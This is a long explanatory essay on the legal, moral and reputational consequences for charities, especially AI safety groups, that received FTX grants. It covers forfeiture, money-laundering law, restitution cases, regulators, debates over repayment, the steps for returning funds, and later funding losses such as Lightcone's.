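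Forfeiture is much less of a threat once the charity has spent the money. Prosecutors can take the proceeds of the crime and any property they can trace to those proceeds. If the proceeds are gone, the court can order the forfeiture of the defendant's other property, but not the charity's. A charity that has spent its whole grant on salaries has nothing left that came from the crime, though a bankruptcy estate could still demand the amount of the grant.

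Unspent money is also harder to claim if the donor had mixed it with honest income. In the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Daugerdas* (2018), tax lawyer Paul Daugerdas had earned fees from fraudulent tax shelters and gave his wife, Eleanor, accounts containing money his law firm had paid him. She argued that the firm had mixed the fraudulent fees with legitimate ones. The judges agreed that the government's title to actual proceeds would defeat a gift. But the government's title to substitute property does not date back to the crime, so Eleanor might win if the firm had mixed the fees so that they couldn't be separated. Her petition hadn't alleged this, and the court let her amend it. The court assumed, without deciding, that mixing in the firm's account would be enough.

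FTX grantees could have argued that their grants were not traceable to the fraud, because the money came from accounts that mixed customer and company funds, and FTX took in about a billion dollars a year in trading fees. Prosecutors might then have had to claim the grants as substitute property. Trial judges have variously dated the government's interest in such property from the indictment, the conviction or the forfeiture order, all of which came after the grants. But forfeiture for money laundering covers any property "involved in" the offence, whether or not it is proceeds, so an account through which Bankman-Fried had laundered customers' deposits might be forfeitable as a whole. No court has had to decide this for a charitable grant from FTX.

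A charity fighting forfeiture would gain little by arguing that FTX's customers were getting their money back. Bankman-Fried made that argument against his own forfeiture order, and Parker replied that Congress had tied the amount to the defendant's gains. The argument is stronger against a bankruptcy estate, which can recover payments only for the estate's benefit.

### How prosecutors treated FTX's donations

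On 13 December 2022 Damian Williams, the US Attorney in Manhattan, announced the charges against Bankman-Fried. He also asked "any person, entity, or political campaign" that had received "stolen customer money" to return it, as the Washington Free Beacon's *SDNY Drops Eight Indictments Against Top Dem Donor* reported. The request covered charities as well as politicians. It had no legal force, but afterwards a grantee could hardly claim it had not been warned.

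Goba (2023), in *Prosecutors to lawmakers*, described a letter in which prosecutors called Bankman-Fried's donations proceeds of his crimes and asked politicians to pay the money to the US Marshals Service instead of FTX. FTX had already sent letters asking recipients to return the money by 28 February. Some recipients therefore had two demands for the same donation, with different payees.

Of 59 political campaigns that NBC and CNBC contacted in December 2022, 25 said they would donate their FTX money to state and local charities, and only three said they would return it or wait for investigators' instructions. The prosecutors' letter included no instructions for money that had already gone to charity. A food bank that accepted one of these donations would have become a later recipient of FTX money, and it probably would not have had a lawyer to point this out.

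By March 2024, 251 candidates and committees had paid the government $3,348,957, an average of about $13,300 each, according to the U.S. government's sentencing memorandum (2024). Eight had paid the estate another $281,356. These payments totaled about 9 percent of the roughly $40 million in campaign contributions that Goba reported. CoinDesk's *Private Jets, Political Cash Among $1B in Sam Bankman-Fried's Forfeited Assets* (2025) reported that the final forfeiture order, issued in February 2025, listed more than 250 returned political donations, two private jets and $606 million from the sale of Robinhood shares.

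Prosecutors could have used the same theory against charities. They told the judge that Bankman-Fried's contributions to the FTX Foundation, and to his brother's pandemic-prevention group, were "charity with other people's money", because he had paid for them with customers' funds routed through Alameda. But the property they described in the memorandum was financial accounts, cryptocurrency, aircraft and political contributions, not charitable grants. One likely reason is that the political donations were themselves illegal, since Bankman-Fried had made some of them in other executives' names. Another is that the estate was already pursuing the charities. Prosecutors in another case might pursue charities themselves, and if the donor is solvent, there will be no bankruptcy estate to do it.

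Whether a charity repays the estate or prosecutors also affects which victims benefit. The estate pays creditors in the order set by bankruptcy law. Prosecutors said they would return forfeited assets to victims through remission, in which the Justice Department reviews victims' claims and pays them directly. They counted FTX's shareholders, who had put in about $1.72 billion, as victims too. They expected that the bankruptcy would almost certainly not cover the shareholders' losses. Before repaying, a group should get written confirmation from both the estate and the prosecutors, because paying one does not automatically end the other's claim.

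### Spending money after learning where it came from

A group that unknowingly receives tainted funds is not laundering money, but its legal position changes if it still has some of the money when it learns of the fraud. The main American statute, section 1956 of Title 18, covers transactions meant to promote a crime, conceal its proceeds, evade tax or avoid reporting rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026). A charity normally has none of these aims when it pays its staff.

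Section 1957 is the greater concern because it requires no such purpose. The offence, as quoted in an Eleventh Circuit opinion, is to "knowingly" carry out a monetary transaction of more than $10,000 in "criminally derived property" that comes from one of a list of crimes, including wire fraud. Suppose a group has $250,000 of its FTX grant left in December 2022 and pays a $15,000 conference bill from it. An indictment is only an allegation, so the group may not yet know the money is stolen. After guilty pleas by the donor's colleagues and a jury's verdict, the director would find it much harder to deny knowing. Prosecutors would still have to show that the $15,000 came from the fraud, which is difficult because the accounts were mixed.

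Even moving the $250,000 into a separate account is a transaction of more than $10,000. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a charity for setting money aside for victims, but it is sensible to freeze the balance on the books and ask a lawyer before making the transfer.

State law on stolen goods can also apply. In 2007 Tom Girardi, a California lawyer, used money stolen from clients to buy his wife $750,000 diamond earrings. His firm's bankruptcy trustee argued that she was committing a new offence under the state's penal code by refusing to return them after she learned this. The judge ordered her to give them up but said that, at least for the purposes of that case, she had not known they were stolen. Earrings are easier to identify than money in a charity's bank account, and the dispute involved no criminal charge. The argument could still worry a Californian group that had an unspent grant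 in a separate account and a letter explaining where the money came from.

In Britain, it is an offence to acquire, use, possess or transfer criminal property, and suspicion about the money's origin can be enough to put a charity at risk. A charity that suspects a grant is tainted can send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA) and ask for consent to deal with the money, which lawyers call a defence against money laundering. Under section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the NCA has seven working days to refuse, starting on the first working day after the request. If the charity hears nothing in that time, it can normally go ahead. If the NCA refuses, a 31-day moratorium begins, which gives investigators time to seek a court order freezing the money and which a court can now extend. If the moratorium ends without such an order, the charity has its defence.

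Consent protects the charity only against a money-laundering charge. According to guidance from the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, some people have wrongly taken it for official clearance of the money. An estate or a victim can still claim the grant. The authorities can also sue to recover criminal property without a prosecution, and the act again protects people who received it in good faith only if they gave value for it, according to a commentary on i-law.

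### Victims' own claims

FTX's customers left it to the bankruptcy estate to recover money from the charities, but a victim may sue a charity directly if the donor never goes bankrupt. If the victim can trace the stolen money into a particular asset, a court may impose a constructive trust, which treats the charity as holding that asset on the victim's behalf. The other main claim is for unjust enrichment, which makes the charity repay what it gained at the victim's expense. This claim does not depend on the asset surviving, so a charity that has spent the money needs another defence.

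Charities did badly in the English Diplock litigation. Caleb Diplock, who died in 1936, left the remainder of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" causes that his executors were to choose. They distributed about £200,000 among 139 charities. In 1944 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared the gift invalid because a benevolent cause need not be charitable in law, so the wording was too vague for a court to enforce. The money should have gone to Diplock's relatives, who recovered what they could from the executors and then sued the charities for the rest.

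The relatives won in the House of Lords in *Ministry of Health v. Simpson* (1951). The charities had done nothing wrong. They had received the money from executors who thought the will was valid, and some had already spent it. The judges held that the charities still had to repay it, but without interest and only to the extent that the relatives could not recover it from the executors. Earlier in the case, the Court of Appeal had refused to let the relatives claim a share of buildings that charities had altered with the money, because an innocent charity might have had to sell a building to pay them.

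English law has since given more protection to people who spend money in good faith. In *Lipkin Gorman v. Karpnale* (1991), a solicitor had stolen from his firm's client account and gambled the money at a London club. The House of Lords recognised a general defence of change of position, which reduces or cancels what a recipient owes if it spent the money in good faith and making it repay would be unjust. Lord Goff thought that someone who received stolen money from a thief and gave it to charity in good faith should not have to repay the victim. This reasoning would help an AI safety regrantor that had passed on a grant before hearing of the fraud.

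*Simpson*, which concerned a dead man's estate, has not been overruled, but a charity with the same facts today would have good grounds to plead the newer defence. The charity must show that it spent the money because it had received it. A group that hired two extra researchers because of a grant could show this, but one that used the grant for rent it would have paid anyway probably could not. Spending after the group learns of the fraud does not count. The Proceeds of Crime Act contains a similar defence for civil recovery by the authorities.

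American courts also recognise change of position as a defence to unjust enrichment claims, but charities cannot use it against fraudulent-transfer claims, as Scholes showed. A group that spent a fraudster's grant in good faith might therefore defeat a victim's lawsuit and later lose to a bankruptcy trustee over the same money.

### Regulators

Regulators supervise the charity itself and seldom collect money for the donor's victims. Effective Ventures' British charity reported the FTX bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed. The charity then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The other trustees excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy. A month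 after the charity reported the bankruptcy, the Commission opened a statutory inquiry that lasted 17 months.

The Commission based its favourable finding partly on how the trustees had handled the FTX money. They had set it aside from the charity's other funds and obtained a defence against money laundering from the NCA. They later repaid the estate on independent legal advice. The Commission took no part in negotiating the settlement and heard about it only after the trustees had agreed to it, so its approval of their conduct is not a ruling that they owed the money.

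The inquiry also found weaknesses unrelated to the source of the money. It had been unclear when the two connected trustees were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed. Staff had not followed the charity's financial policies consistently, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's funding. Both connected trustees resigned during the inquiry. The inquiry was also extended to cover an older safeguarding incident after the charity reported it in February 2023. A group investigated over one donor's money should expect the regulator to look at how it is run as well.

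In the United States, state attorneys general do much of the work of regulating charities. They can generally demand a charity's records and sue directors who misuse its assets. Because they are supposed to protect charitable funds, they might object if a board gave money to a claimant with a weak case. But an attorney general can also sue a fraudster on behalf of the state's residents, and may then want the charity to help recover the residents' money.

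The Internal Revenue Service can audit a charity and revoke its tax exemption if insiders have profited from it, but it has no general power to return a donor's gift to the people the donor cheated. If a donor owed federal tax and gave away assets while insolvent, the agency can, as a creditor, try to collect the tax from the recipient, usually under the state's fraudulent-transfer law. It does not have to wait for a bankruptcy to do this.

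### Records and subpoenas

Many groups that are never sued still have to produce documents for someone else's lawsuit. In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before a demand arrives. FTX grantees therefore had reason, from the day of the bankruptcy, to save their records, including grant applications, emails and chats with the funder, and to turn off automatic deletion in messaging apps. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation or bankruptcy case is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

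With the court's permission, a bankruptcy estate can demand documents from almost anyone who knows about the debtor's affairs. A subpoena like the one the FTX estate sought for the Center for AI Safety requires someone to find the records, remove those that are legally privileged and negotiate over the rest. Even 20 hours of a senior bankruptcy lawyer's time could cost as much as some small grantees received from FTX. The recipient can ask the court to narrow the request, but that also takes lawyers' time.

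Documents that a grantee gives the estate may reach prosecutors or the donor. Bankman-Fried complained that Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's lawyers, had received more than 150 requests from prosecutors and had given them analyses of hundreds of thousands of documents. The appeals judges held that this did not make the firm part of the prosecution. The estate also produced about a million documents to Bankman-Fried for his defence. A grantee answering the estate's questions should therefore write as though prosecutors, and perhaps the donor, will read the reply.

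An inquiry can also reach people outside the charity. The Charity Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents and information from Effective Ventures' trustees and from a range of third parties, whom it did not name.

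## Should a group return money that no court has ordered it to return?

Few of the people and groups that took FTX's money faced a lawsuit over it, so most had to decide for themselves whether to give it back. They were debating this on the Effective Altruism Forum by the first weekend after the bankruptcy. Some argued that stolen money belongs to its victims, whatever good it could do elsewhere. Others thought that an innocent recipient owes nothing for money it has already spent, or that a group should protect its work and leave the question to the courts.

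### Stolen money and good causes

ARC said that its grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The forum post *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, by an anonymous outsider to effective altruism, went further and told grantees to return all of it. If a man tosses you a wallet and runs off, and seconds later the owner arrives and explains that the man robbed him, you did nothing wrong by catching the wallet, but you now know who owns it.

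Some forum participants answered that grantees should keep whatever the law let them keep. They reasoned that if a few thousand dollars can save a life, and research on preventing catastrophes is worth even more, then refunding a cryptocurrency trader is a poor use of the money. But Bankman-Fried could have used the same argument to justify taking the deposits. Its defenders replied that theft destroys the trust people need to do business with each other, and that an innocent group keeping a gift does not. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why FTX's customers should pay for research they never chose to support.

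One commenter on the outsider's post asked whether people would give the same answer if FTX had funded opera singers. Anyone who would let the AI researchers keep their grants but not the singers is claiming a right to make crime victims donate to a favoured cause.

FTX's customers keep their claim to the grant money even if it would cover little of what they are owed. Another commenter calculated that the grants came to less than 2 percent of FTX's debt to depositors, and argued that returning them would ruin grantees and barely help customers. The hardship to grantees is the better objection, but it applies mostly to money they no longer have.

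### Money already spent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the AI safety field, argued the day after the bankruptcy that grantees had sold FTX a service. In *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* (2022), he compared them to the company that supplied FTX's electricity, which nobody expected to give back what FTX had paid, and to a plumber who unwittingly fixes a criminal's toilet and keeps his fee. He thought critics targeted charity workers because they were more likely than a sports arena to take such criticism seriously. He accepted that someone who could no longer do the work might return part of the grant once it was clear that the money would reach customers, after keeping enough to cover a month's job search.

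The comparison works better for people than for organisations. A researcher who left a job to work on an FTX grant gave up a salary, so repaying the grant would leave her worse off than if FTX had never existed. Another forum participant pointed out that if a fraudster gives a cancer charity $500,000 and it spends the money on cancer research, the charity has done what it exists to do and has lost nothing. Repaying the $500,000 would leave it roughly where it would have been without the gift, except for projects it would not otherwise have started.

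That exception matters for many AI safety groups. ARC thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not have done without FTX, and that had poorer prospects of raising more. A group that hired two people and rented an office only because of the grant would have to take money from work unrelated to FTX to repay it. A richer charity that used a grant for research it had already planned saved its own money, so in a sense it still has the grant.

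The outsider who had demanded everything back conceded in the comments that it was "asking too much" to expect people to return money they had spent. The two sides were then close to agreeing that unspent money should go back. The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass reached the same conclusion years later. FTX had given her two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022, and she had about 20 percent, or more than $6,000, left when the exchange collapsed. She counted the salaries she had paid, including her own, as earned, and said the same would be true of tax due on the grants. Her contact at the fund had already agreed that she could use the remainder for a new project, but she thought this would reward the theft.

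Her reason for repaying does not depend on the victims' losses. Modern economies rely on people trusting strangers with their money, and each theft damages that trust a little. Usually it is enough to stop thieves from keeping what they stole. But if a thief steals to fund certain projects, letting those projects keep the money gives him what he wanted. Yudkowsky called this the one really strong argument for repaying, though he would have left it to a future billionaire to pay FTX's victims in full with interest.

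### Waiting for the courts

A group can accept all this and still wait to send money. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that the process would take years and that people should not rush into big decisions while highly emotional. Grantees would receive formal notice of any claim and could then defend against it, negotiate or go to court. FTX invited voluntary repayments that December and said it would charge interest only from the day it sued, so waiting until then added no interest.

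Some people also feared that lawyers' fees would use up the returned money, or that FTX's investors would get it before its customers. Others thought it was not grantees' place to judge this, since a court was supervising the process and grantees had no mandate to design a better one.

The argument for waiting does much less to justify never paying. The estate ignored the smallest grants because collecting them cost too much, so its decision is not evidence of who had the better claim to the money. A group can legitimately contest a demand in court if the estate has the facts wrong or is claiming a payment from an honest period of the donor's business. That justification does not cover a group that holds unspent stolen money and hopes the deadline passes before anyone notices.

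### Does the duty survive if customers are repaid?

ARC had left itself room to reconsider if FTX's customers and creditors were repaid, and in May 2024 FTX proposed to repay them. Under the plan published by TMCnet (2024), all non-governmental creditors would receive the full value of their claims as set by the bankruptcy court, plus interest at up to 9 percent from the start of the case. The 98 percent of creditors with claims under $50,000 would get at least 118 percent of those claims, according to The Block's *FTX plans to pay billions more to creditors for compensation* (2024). Payments are continuing, and FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026.

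Customers who had kept dollars on the exchange did fairly well from the repayments, but those who had kept cryptocurrency did not, because the court valued it at November 2022 prices. The blogger estimated that bitcoin had risen sixfold by the time she wrote her essay. At that point, a customer who had lost one bitcoin and received 118 percent of its old price could have bought back about a fifth of a bitcoin.

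The argument that late repayments would only enrich the government is mostly wrong. The IRS claimed $24 billion but settled for $200 million in cash and $685 million that ranked behind other creditors, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, claimed $8.7 billion and also agreed to be paid after customers. It was to put whatever it recovered into a special fund for customers and lenders of digital assets, according to FX News Group's *FTX submits plan of reorganization at Court* and a filing by the liquidators of FTX's Bahamian company, PwC's *Summons re Sanctions of the First Amended GSA* (2024). The IRS's $685 million was to be paid after the CFTC's share, and Aleks Gilbert of DL News wrote that, on FTX's own assumptions, there would probably be nothing left to pay it. A grant returned in 2024 would therefore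 most likely have gone to people who had used FTX or lent to it.

Some FTX customers had sold their claims. In the weeks after the collapse, one forum participant put the market price of FTX debt at 5 to 8 cents on the dollar. A customer who sold a $10,000 claim for 8 cents on the dollar received $800, and the buyer stood to collect about $11,800 under the bankruptcy plan. Anything a charity returned after the sale went to the buyer, who had taken a risk but was not a victim of the fraud. A customer who sold later, at a higher price, might have gained indirectly from returned donations, since buyers pay more when they expect the estate to recover more.

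The duty to compensate victims weakened as the estate recovered, though it never quite disappeared. The blogger's reason for giving up unspent money still applied, because keeping it would have let Bankman-Fried's favoured projects benefit from the theft. She emailed the estate for months and got no reply. If it still did not answer, she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a food charity, because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty.

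Nobody could have known this in 2022, when debt trading at a few cents on the dollar implied that most customers' money was gone. A group that set its unspent grant aside could wait for better information and still repay, while one that spent the money, assuming customers would recover theirs, was taking a risk with it, as FTX had.

### What directors may give away

The blogger owned her leftover money, so she could give it to a food charity, but the directors of an AI safety charity usually could not do the same with its assets. They must use those assets for the charity's stated purposes, which do not include feeding people. The same duty limits how much they can voluntarily give to victims of a fraud.

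A charity can more easily justify returning money when there is a plausible legal claim to it, since a settlement protects the rest of its funds. An American board that repaid FTX's estate in 2023 could point to a strong fraudulent-transfer claim. After the estate's deadline to sue passed in November 2024, the claim was no longer enforceable, so a board that repaid the money would need another reason, such as keeping the confidence of other donors. The board should record that reason in its minutes in case the state attorney general asks about the payment.

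A charity that has already spent its FTX money would have to repay it from other funds, but it cannot legally use another funder's grant for interpretability research to pay a debt to a bankrupt exchange. Unless it has unrestricted reserves, it must ask its donors for permission to use their grants, as Effective Ventures did.

In England and Wales, a gift becomes a charitable asset once the charity accepts it, as Pinsent Masons explains, and trustees can generally return it only if they are legally or morally obliged to. The Charity Commission told trustees in *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) to start from a position of accepting donations and to weigh the risks before returning one. The Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* allows trustees to return gifts only in exceptional circumstances and requires them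 to document the decision.

Advisers disagree about how freely charities can return gifts. In *Complexities of accepting donations*, the accountancy firm Larking Gowen takes the view that charities usually have a general legal power to do so, and suggests that they consider how long ago they received the money and whether they can afford to repay it. The law firm Withers is more cautious in *Major gifts and new Charity Commission guidance*. The Commission used to think that a general power was usually not enough, and Withers believes many charities still need a formal order from the Commission.

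If the law does not require repayment and the trustees can't show that it would serve the charity, they may still be able to make what the Charity Commission calls a moral or "ex gratia" payment. The test in the Commission's *How charities can make a moral, or ‘ex gratia’, payment (CC7)* is whether the trustees could reasonably be regarded as having a moral obligation to pay. An FTX grant resembles two of the guidance's examples, a donor who discovers that he could not afford his gift and a painting that someone took unlawfully from its owners during the Second World War.

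Trustees can make small moral payments on their own authority. The limit for each payment rises with the charity's income, from £1,000 for the smallest charities to £20,000 for those with more than £1 million a year. A charity with an income of £800,000 that wanted to return an unspent £50,000 grant on moral grounds would exceed its £10,000 limit and have to apply to the Commission first. Splitting the payment into five instalments would not avoid this. If the Commission refused, the trustees could appeal to a tribunal. These limits did not apply to Effective Ventures' much larger repayment, because it settled a legal claim.

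Discomfort about a donor does not by itself create a moral obligation to return a gift. In 2018 a scandal over the Presidents Club's men-only fundraising dinners left many charities with money from a discredited source. Great Ormond Street Hospital's charity kept its £530,000 because the case did not meet the test for such an obligation, according to Muckle LLP. The guests had behaved badly, but the money was theirs to give, whereas FTX's customers could argue that FTX had given away money that belonged to them. Mills & Reeve's *Returning and refusing donations guidance published this morning* (2024) lists gifts of money that the donor did not own among those a charity must return, but because FTX's accounts were mixed, a trustee would struggle to show this for any particular grant.

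### How to return the money safely

A group that decides to repay, or thinks it might, can protect itself by taking these steps in order:

1. Stop spending the donor's money and set aside what is left. ARC did this before it knew whom to pay. If the group needs the money for wages that it already owes, it should ask a lawyer before using it.

2. Keep every record, including bank statements that show how much was left on the day the news broke. The moral argument turns on what the group had already spent by then, and so may the negotiation.

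3. Hire a bankruptcy lawyer, and keep anyone with ties to the donor out of the decision. If the lawyer recommends repaying, consider a second opinion, as an anonymous member of one affected group suggested in *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*. The lawyer can also say whether the group could claim as a creditor after repaying. Individual grantees need tax advice too, because they may have paid income tax on the grant.

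4. Get a signed release from the estate before sending any money. Without one, a group that has paid voluntarily may face a second demand for the same grant. The release should also protect any regrantees, and the group needs a separate assurance from prosecutors.

5. Pay the estate, and not individual victims or another charity. A gift to one ruined customer does not reduce what the estate can demand. FTX warned politicians of this in February 2023, after some of them had given its donations to charity, according to The Block's *FTX debtors want political donations returned by end of the month* (2023). The Democratic Party's national committees instead set aside more than $1 million and waited for instructions from the bankruptcy lawyers. Confirm the payment details with the lawyers named on the court docket. The Aceso Under Glass blogger once ignored an email claiming to be from the estate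 because it looked like a scam. In Scotland, the King's Foundation returned a gift to the charity whose bank account it had come from, which passed the money to a third charity instead of the original donor, according to the regulator, OSCR's *Inquiry Report*.

If the estate does not reply, the lawyer should check whether it still has time to sue before the group treats the matter as closed. *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025), a forum post by Open Philanthropy's counsel, explains that a demand letter does not pause the deadline for suing in the United States, so grantees who had received only a letter were probably safe there. Recipients in other countries could still be sued under local law. In New Zealand, for example, the limit can be six years, so a claim over a 2022 grant could be brought until 2028.

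## How much does a tainted donor cost a group in reputation and later funding?

Even after a group has settled with the estate, people may trust it less, other funders may avoid it, and opponents may use the donor's name against it. Public trust fell only slightly after FTX, at least where pollsters measured it. Losing another large funder can cost far more than a clawback, but it is harder to show that the tainted money caused the loss.

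### What the public noticed

The FTX scandal did little damage to public opinion of effective altruism, largely because so few people had heard of the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asks people who say they know the term to explain it. Its analysis *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that 19 percent of 6,130 Americans in an early survey claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6 percent passed the strictest checks. In October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, about 16 percent claimed to know the term, and 1 to 3 percent seemed to know it, depending on the test. Awareness showed no sign of a dramatic rise after the scandal, though polls struggle to detect small changes in figures this low.

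Rethink Priorities then surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Of the 1 to 2 percent who knew what effective altruism was, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. Under the stricter test of awareness, those who had also heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not.

That gap may exaggerate the scandal's effect, since people who remember FTX probably follow the news more closely and may differ in other ways. The sample is also small, at 1 to 2 percent of 5,600 people, or about 55 to 110. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, only 51 percent of the strictly tested group were positive and 38 percent were negative, but Rethink could not reliably distinguish the two years' results. Memories of the scandal are also fading, as the share of adults who had heard of FTX fell from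 19 to 16 percent between the two surveys.

Results among students were similar. In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a compilation of early polling, Ben West reported that only 13 of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had heard it. One reader objected that these questions would miss students who had heard of the movement elsewhere and thought less of it because of FTX.

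People inside the movement reacted much more strongly. Rethink surveyed them in December 2022, and 1,312 answered its questions on FTX, according to *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Over 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score afterwards and 4 percent a higher one. Satisfaction had not recovered a year later, when it was 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse, according to *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024). This matters to AI safety groups that hire from the movement, although the respondents were judging the movement and its leaders, not groups that had taken FTX's money.

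None of these surveys asked about AI safety groups. They also missed the people whose good opinion such a group most needs, such as legislators' staff, officials and machine-learning researchers. A group that briefs a few dozen congressional offices could lose half of them without affecting a national poll. West had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared.

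### Whether one charity's scandal spreads to others

Research on other scandals suggests that harm spreads mainly to organisations that people put in the same category. In *Once bitten, twice shy* (2022), Chou, Myung and Hsu ran six studies, some with real donations. People who had seen one organisation betray someone's trust were less willing to trust a new one, but only if the two shared a group label. If the same holds for FTX, a research group that describes itself as part of effective altruism risks more reputational harm than one that does similar work under another name.

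Misconduct can nearly eliminate people's willingness to give to the charity responsible while only slightly reducing their willingness to give to others. In *Charity Misconduct on Public Health Issues Impairs Willingness to Offer Help*, Yin, Mao and Ke (2021) showed 440 people in China an invented news story about a charity that had either used donations properly or misused them. On a 100-point scale, willingness to give to that charity was 72 among people who read about proper use and under 6 among those who read about misuse. Willingness to give to any charity they chose was 76 and 70, respectively. Most participants were students, and they reported their intentions minutes after reading the story.

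Surveys taken around the 2018 scandal over the conduct of Oxfam, a British aid charity, in Haiti measured this outside the laboratory. In Britain, the consultancy nfpSynergy found that the share of people with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities had fallen from 60 to 54 percent, Sight Magazine reported. The damage was mainly to aid agencies, which earlier controversies had already hurt. In Australia, Devpolicy compared a survey of more than 1,000 people in late 2017 with one of 500 in March 2018, just after the height of the scandal. Average trust in Australian aid charities had dropped by 0.2 points on a scale from zero to ten, which could have been chance.

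Small changes in reputation can still affect income. *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits* (Grant and Potoski, 2015) analysed 3,413 charities from 1993 to 2008. When the evaluator Charity Navigator displayed a charity's rating beside those of its peers, charities doing similar work in the same region came to share a reputation, which affected the donations they received.

Most of this research covers charities that did wrong themselves. A group that unknowingly took a fraudster's grant is closer to a victim, and donors may judge it more kindly. But American charities that disclosed a theft or other diversion of their assets also received fewer donations afterwards, and donations fell further when the news covered it. They fell less when the charity reported recovering more of the money and improving its governance.

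### Losing other funders

The largest loss for most grantees was FTX's own money. West gathered accounts from fundraisers for projects at Effective Ventures, the largest known recipient of that money. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and most had hardly changed. He guessed that fundraising for particular causes had barely suffered, while fundraising for the movement itself had suffered mildly or moderately. These were impressions from one set of organisations seven months after the collapse. Both categories include AI safety groups, since some research a particular problem and others mostly recruit and train people.

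Lightcone did much worse. Besides FTX, its two main funders had been Open Philanthropy, which had given it more than $8 million over several years, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes at length from Lightcone's 2024 appeal. In the appeal, Lightcone said that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, and that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs for Dustin Moskovitz".

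From 2023 on, Lightcone spent $3 million a year, down from $8 million. Some of the missing $5 million had come from FTX, so Good Ventures does not account for the whole drop. Still, the drop in a single year was more than twice the $2.3 million that Lightcone spent on its settlement and lawyers. Two cryptocurrency donors, Jed McCaleb and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, helped keep it going in 2023 with $1 million each.

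Pollock guessed that Good Ventures withdrew because of FTX. He noted that the foundation's public statement was far vaguer than Lightcone's account, and he dismissed the statement as public relations. Some other explanations fit the evidence better.

By Lightcone's own account, the new rule excluded almost any "rationality community building", meaning work to develop the community around LessWrong and its ideas about clear thinking. The rule would therefore exclude Lightcone even if it had never taken money from FTX. Effective Ventures had received more than six times as much FTX money as Lightcone. If Habryka was right that Open Philanthropy was the main donor to Effective Ventures' settlement, the funder was willing to help a grantee out of its FTX troubles and probably had no general aversion to FTX grantees.

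Open Philanthropy had also cut its funding for Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong before Good Ventures ruled Lightcone out. Two of these projects helped other donors distribute grants, and Habryka said at the time that Open Philanthropy's staff seemed to think they were a waste of time and money, which is a judgement about the work itself. In a forum exchange with Habryka, Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. He wanted these causes to have more funders and thought the causes would be better off in the long run if groups looked elsewhere for money.

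Moskovitz may have worried about how Lightcone would reflect on him, but FTX was only one possible reason. In June 2024, a month after the FTX estate sued, the Guardian covered the suit and also reported that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at conferences at Lighthaven, Lightcone's converted hotel. Protos, which summarised the story, described one of these events, a prediction-market conference whose guests included someone who had written a paper defending eugenics.

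The lawsuit and the guest list were unrelated, but readers met them as one story about a right-wing venue bought with stolen money. Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into the purchase, but he replied to the Guardian only after it had published. Anyone deciding that summer whether to stay associated with Lightcone had both problems in mind, and outsiders can't tell how much each one affected the decision.

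A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure was still without several of its former institutional funders. It blamed "political or institutional constraints on their giving" and said none had stopped because they doubted its cost-effectiveness. This is Lightcone's own account, and funders seldom publish their reasons. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

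### When opponents point to a group's funders

The donor in the best-documented recent case was not accused of fraud. In August 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who is now a competitor, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. It used the lawsuit to subpoena non-profits that had criticised the plan. NBC News counted at least seven of them in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

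One group OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, a California law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that it demanded all his private communications about the bill, which was still before the legislature. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a standard way to gather information. He said that Encode's support for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI raised legitimate questions, as did its funding, which he said it had not "fully disclosed".

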